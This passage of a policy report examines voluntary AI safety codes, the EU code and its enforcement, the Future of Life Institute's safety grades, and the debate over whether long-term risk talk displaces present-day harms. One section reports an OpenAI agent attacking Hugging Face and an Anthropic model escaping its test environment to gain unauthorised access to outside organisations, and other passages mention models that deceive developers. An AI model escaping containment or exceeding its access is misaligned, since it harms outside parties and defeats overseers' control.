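According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the OECD found that larger developers tend to have more advanced systems for assessing systemic and society-wide risks. Smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and give information directly to their clients in contracts. This split is similar to the one between frontier developers and firms that supply other businesses, but not identical, since Microsoft and Salesforce are both large and sell to businesses.

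The smaller firms' approach makes sense for a company that knows its customers. The software firm in the hiring example could use its contract to warn the supermarket chain that the CV-ranking tool has not been checked for disability bias. The supermarket would learn more from this than from any public report by the developer of the underlying model, but the rejected applicant would never see the contract.

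The OECD's category of "society-wide" risks does little to show which camp's concerns get more attention, because it could include both discrimination by thousands of employers and a pandemic. The evidence also comes from organisations that volunteered to describe themselves, and they may well be more careful than those that did not.

According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants said that reporting had helped them coordinate internally and compare their practices with others'. They also asked for more structured answers and for separate modules for developers and deployers. A module for deployers could bring in the employers and public offices that the G7 code leaves out. The OECD has since prepared a second version of the reporting framework to attract a wider range of organisations.

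### Separate grades for current harms and existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a more direct comparison of the two emphases. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June. The areas include current harms and existential safety, or how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

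| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai (China) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F |

The institute is a party to the dispute. Its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks, and it organised the 2023 letter that asked for a pause in training. Companies can also earn credit in the index for endorsing another of the institute's campaigns, an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute chose the six areas that the experts graded. Three of them (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety) deal mainly with severe dangers, and each counts as much towards the overall grade as current harms does.

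The institute also takes present-day harms seriously. When it released an earlier edition, its president, Max Tegmark, cited both AI-powered hacking and chatbots that drive people to psychosis and self-harm. He complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. He wants binding standards, as do many rights groups.

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. The two grades measure different things, so this does not show that companies neglect long-term risks in favour of present-day ones. The experts judged current harms largely by how products perform on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, military use and companies' responses to serious incidents. They judged existential safety by plans, monitoring and research for a problem that nobody has solved. Part of the gap may reflect how much harder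 that problem is.

The grade for current harms also leaves out much of what civil society groups complain about. It covers fairness through benchmarks, but the index includes no audit of how employers or welfare offices use a model. One of the experts called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that benchmark results should count as a minimum, and plans to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to users' mental health.

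Real incidents lowered several grades. xAI received a failing grade partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. The experts also cited lawsuits over self-harm and deaths linked to chatbots, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety. All of these companies had promised to manage the risks of their models, either to the White House or to governments at the Seoul summit.

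### The Seoul promises after two years

The index also helps check whether companies kept two of the Seoul promises: to publish a safety framework, and to withhold any model that safeguards cannot make safe enough. The first promise probably changed what companies did. Meta published its first framework, and xAI a draft of one, in February 2025, the month the commitment fell due. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the index had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had not, although both had accepted the commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. Both clearly breached the commitments, but these were voluntary and neither company faced a penalty under them.

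The second promise has weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some of the new wording makes the decision to pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the weakened pledges as the main news in the institute's report.

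A serious argument for such conditions is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from less careful developers. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop, and the promise will have no effect in the situation it was written for. The retreat also counts against the idea that companies prioritize long-term risks because they take them more seriously, since the companies were willing to name those risks but became less willing to commit to stopping because of them.

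### How a study could measure reduced harm

Scores for documents, plans and benchmarks do not show whether a code made anyone safer. To find out, researchers would need to measure a harm before and after companies signed, and compare the change with that at companies that did not sign.

Suppose that researchers submit the same 1,000 pairs of matched CVs to models from both groups. Before the code, the shortlisting rate is six percentage points lower for women than for men in each group. A year later the gap is four points for signatories and five for the rest. The signatories improved by two points, but one of those points probably had nothing to do with the code:

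(6 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 1

The code's estimated effect is therefore one point, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That is doubtful, because companies that sign may be the ones already making an effort.

Catastrophic risks have no comparable outcome to count. Researchers could instead measure how long skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards, which indicates how hard misuse is but not how likely a disaster is. In the EU, it would also be hard to separate the code's effect from the law's, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. None of the studies of the White House, G7 or Seoul texts attempted such a comparison, so they cannot show that a code reduced either present-day harms or long-term risks.

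### Who signed the EU code

The first 26 companies to sign the EU code included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. Meta refused, and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It dismissed the rest of the code as "overreach", and no Chinese company appeared on the first list, TechInformed noted. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), although Meta's refusal suggests that they had a choice.

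The list has since become shorter. The European Commission named 28 full signatories in an earlier version and 21, besides xAI, in September 2026. The companies no longer listed, such as Accexible and Lawise, include none of the leading developers. The number of signatures is a poor measure of safety, since the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

Those companies must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as the four specified risks, but their public frameworks contain little evidence that they do. OpenAI's framework covers only the four specified risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that the latest revision of Google DeepMind's framework adds material on manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. These topics also fall under the severe risks.

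Some signatories publish work on bias. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point each for reporting on societal risks, based on documents published before the EU code existed. But a company that reports a bias score outside its safety framework has not said what score would make it delay a release, whereas its framework is supposed to set such a limit for weapons and cyberattacks. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases, so the AI Office may know more than the public about how they weighed risks to rights.

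### The Commission's first requests for information

Before it could impose fines, the European Commission held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers gave the AI Office information and discussed how to improve their assessments. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks as examples of the large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address.

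The Commission then asked narrower questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first formal requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

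Discrimination was not among the topics she described. A question about monitoring could still reveal some evidence of it if a developer tracks how recruiters use its model. The AI Office has also opened channels for others to raise the subject. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for firms that build on a model to report problems. The software firm in the hiring example could use the last if a developer withheld the documentation it owes its customers. The office's safety team is small, with about 40 of the 140 staff according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and this may limit how far the office can go beyond severe risks.

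OpenAI and Anthropic faced the hardest questions. The OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during tests in the summer and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, Euractiv reported, so at least one reporting duty worked as legislators intended. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

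dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission was asking, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

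On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore not found that either company broke the law.

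Whether it could do so is disputed, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin cited lawyers who think the Act does not cover testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act has little force at the stage when a developer is most likely to discover that it cannot contain a model.

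The first possible investigations of signatories under the model rules concern cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers that these companies had asked governments to put first. The cases also give some reason to doubt that companies favour long-term risks because promises about them carry no consequences.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The whole industry was weak on access for outsiders, one of the subjects the Commission asked about, in the July index. The experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers paid some of the outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using a model widely before some external testing had finished.

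Both companies offered outside evaluators more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

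These groups specialise mostly in dangers from the models themselves. METR is best known for measuring how much work a model can do without human help, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Transluce builds tools for discovering unexpected behaviour, which could include present-day harms such as harmful advice to users. None of the four specialises primarily in employment discrimination or consumer protection. An evaluator with good access could study how a model ranks job applicants, but only if someone included that work in its scope.

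Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can publish its findings but cannot stop a release.

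## Whether attention to long-term risks displaces present-day harms

Some critics argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention and money from the harms AI already causes. They would see the new outside evaluators' focus on dangers from the models themselves as a typical example. If they are right, each severe risk that drafters add to a code makes a company less likely to look for bias in hiring.

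### The distraction claim in 2023

The claim became prominent in 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives began warning of human extinction. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. In June, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors mainly objected that doomsday talk fuelled a race between nations that benefited technology companies, and that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

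In August the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that talk of long-term risks distracts regulators from present harms. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software among these harms. In the version printed the following February, they accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also called the White House commitments "toothless" and complained that they hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. This complaint is only partly fair, since the commitments also cover bias and discrimination, but the exemption for existing models supports it.

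Critics still claim that attention to long-term risks displaces attention to present-day harms. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies were "saying 'look over here'" while their industry damaged the environment and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Distraction could mean that warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about present-day harms, take up lawmakers' time, or absorb the money and staff that companies devote to safety. Findings about one of these effects are little evidence about the others.

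### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). It reports three online experiments from 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance and 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

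The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Another read about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

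The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. A dash means the article reports no such effect for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present-day harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
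| Impact of present-day harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without consistently reducing their concern about present-day harms. In Study 1, that concern rose. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present-day harms than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result that favours the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance results for real ones. The fall did not recur in Study 3. The published figures for that study imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans, but a small one remains possible. Study 3 had no British participants, so its results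 don't indicate whether they react differently.

Campaigners have struggled to make the public worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Because messages about existential risk move so few people, they are unlikely to displace other worries.

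These experiments measure what people think just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as serious without choosing between them, whereas a legislature that spends a week on one bill has less time for others. A survey of the public also cannot measure the effects of lobbying. Google and Microsoft privately asked EU governments to make the assessment of discrimination optional, and their success did not depend on voters becoming less concerned about discrimination.

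### Lawmakers' time

Counting policy documents gives a rough idea of which risks lawmakers focus on. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses language models to classify about 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, by how fully they cover 24 types of risk. In an earlier version of the map, the risks covered by the most documents were security weaknesses, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

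Neither camp's concerns dominate these lists. Privacy, a long-standing concern of rights groups, is near the top. Environmental harm, which Bender says the companies want people to ignore, is near the bottom, but so are risks from interacting agents, which worry many safety researchers.

The data have serious limits. Most of the documents are proposals from the US federal government, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its language models tend to overstate how much the documents cover. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that happen to affect AI, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains, so decades of discrimination law are not counted. A document can earn the top score for a risk with several specific sentences about it, so the score is weak evidence of how much time legislators spent on that risk. Above all, a count cannot show what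 legislators would have done without warnings about extinction.

Individual decisions are more informative. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as severe risks. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, but readers can check the examples. California has since adopted SB 53, its law on the most powerful models, which makes the veto weaker evidence.

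The critics' strongest example is the EU, where the rules for AI models took effect on time but legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems used in hiring. The code probably did not cause the delay, because the Commission had requested the missing technical standards more than a year before drafting of the code began, and different people worked on the standards and the code. The code may still have taken up the time of Commission officials who could have pressed the standards bodies or written interim guidance. The regulation that postponed the hiring rules also banned intimate-image systems, so legislators had not lost interest in present-day harms.

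Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, had been more specific in 2023, suggesting that the extinction statement was really about "slowing/misdirecting/perverting" the AI Act, according to *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023). The Act that passed the following year had rules for both the most advanced models and high-risk uses.

### Companies' safety budgets

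Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2023 that research funding and attention are limited, and CDT Europe later made a similar point about the time of companies' testers. In September 2025 the German rights group AlgorithmWatch wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The group argued that such spending can crowd out work on more immediate risks, such as chatbots that manipulate users' emotions.

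That figure describes a charitable funder, not the companies that sign codes. It also does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have given it to pandemic prevention instead.

To test the claim about companies, researchers would need data on each company's safety staff and spending, broken down by type of risk, over several years. Even those figures would be easy to misread. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 40 of whom work on present-day harms, and it hires 50 more, assigning 45 to long-term risks and 5 to present-day harms. The share working on present-day harms falls from 40% to 30%, but their number rises from 40 to 45. The company has displaced work on present-day harms only if it would otherwise have hired more people for it.

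Companies' output is a poor substitute for such data, but it does not suggest a trade-off. OpenAI scored well on both testing and societal risks under the White House commitments, and the companies with the best grades for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index also had the best grades for current harms. Richer companies can afford more work on both kinds of risk, so these comparisons do not rule out displacement within a single company.

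### The claim that catastrophic risks lose out

Some people worry instead that long-term risks are being neglected. The philosopher Price criticised Nature's editors for overlooking a basic safety rule, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this rule "big bang, low bar". His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials dismissed engineers' warnings about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

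Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species from AI. One objection is that the rule could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

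Price gives a good reason not to dismiss catastrophic risks, but he does not show that concern about present-day harms has left anyone unprepared for them. There is evidence of poor preparation. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports a survey of 272 experts who judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trends, while most rules for AI remained voluntary or lacked strong enforcement. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post and therefore a weaker source, scored 21 laws and other policy instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they handled 29 types of risk, and found an average of 0.64. The instruments barely covered 11 topics, including monitoring for models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

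Neither a gap in preparation nor the delay to the EU's hiring rules is evidence of displacement. Governments may have neglected both kinds of risk because regulation is slow and companies resist it. Newsom's 2024 veto comes closest to an example of displacement. He objected that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive, which is close to what many rights groups say. But he also feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, a concern unrelated to present-day harms. In the EU code, attention to discrimination did not displace severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which stayed compulsory in every draft.

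### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Both displacement claims assume that present-day harms and catastrophic risks are separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present-day harms can grow into catastrophic risks. She distinguishes decisive risks, which are sudden events such as a superintelligent system seizing control, from accumulative risks, which build up through many smaller disruptions. These disruptions weaken the institutions that society depends on, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes irreversible collapse.

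Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Because people no longer trust official information, governments cannot restore order or coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

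One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and proposes computer simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, the scenario describes how such a collapse might happen but not how probable it is.

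The scenario also depends on a cyberattack, a severe risk that the EU code already obliges developers to assess. Present-day harms matter in the scenario mainly because they make the attack harder to survive. Propaganda that destroys trust in public information plays a large part, while a biased CV-ranking tool would contribute only indirectly, by adding to inequality and resentment.

Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced models to guard against decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data to catch accumulative ones. A code for developers is better suited to central oversight, because no single signatory can see how its model's effects combine with those of competitors' models or of software unrelated to general-purpose AI.

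Some sceptics about superintelligence also see work on present concerns as a way to counter longer-term dangers, as the 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argued it would be. One of the essay's examples was an AI system that controls nuclear weapons and behaves unexpectedly, which would be more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one.

### Criticism of the near-term and long-term division

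Researchers were questioning the division years before governments wrote codes. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake and argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, because early choices can limit later ones. For example, a government that lets companies keep their test results secret now may find it hard to demand them when models are more dangerous. People who work on present-day problems could also benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on long-term risks.

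Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, analysed the labels themselves. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up much the same contrasts as the labels in the dispute over codes, including timing, certainty and size. They also distinguished how advanced a system is from when its effects occur, which reveals problems that the usual labels hide:

| | Effects soon | Effects that last for decades |
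|---|---|---|
| Current systems | A hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant | Widespread use of biased tools entrenches inequality between groups |
| Much more advanced systems | A new model helps criminals attack a hospital | People permanently lose control of AI |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the lasting effects of current systems, such as injustices that become irreversible or new norms about privacy. A code that sorts risks into present-day and long-term could also miss these effects, because they are too gradual to resemble a catastrophe and would not show up in a test on one employer's applicants.

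The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, they really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

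The two camps can sometimes cooperate without settling such questions. *Bridging the gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher give algorithm audits as a possible example. A rights group might want audits to find discrimination, while a safety group might want them to find dangerous capabilities. The two groups would agree on the policy but disagree when someone had to decide what the auditors should look for first.

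### Why a code still has to set priorities

Even if present-day harms and long-term risks have common causes, drafters must still decide which tests to require. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that it is hard to favour both the most extreme problems and the best understood ones. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction claim, concede there may be some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

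Sætra and Danaher think ordinary risk management can handle both long-term risks and present-day harms. They compare managing AI risks to running a chemical company, which has to prevent spills now while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. In their illustration, discrimination is extremely likely, while extinction is unlikely but would be far worse. A company would respond to each in proportion. The comparison shows that an organisation can work on both, but a chemical company's managers share a budget and a set of goals, which the parties to a code do not. The parties also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

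Loi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They accept that work on the two kinds of risk could in theory be complementary, but argue that it cannot be while one side counts the value of endless future generations, because no present-day harm can outweigh that. This is a strong objection to putting every risk in a single ranking. Drafters can avoid one by requiring a minimum amount of work on each of several risks, as the EU code does for its four compulsory ones.

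If the EU added discrimination as a fifth specified systemic risk, the largest developers could afford the extra tests, but the AI Office's small safety team would have another analysis to check for every model with systemic risk. The team would have to choose which analyses to read closely, and companies would soon learn which risks it cared about most.
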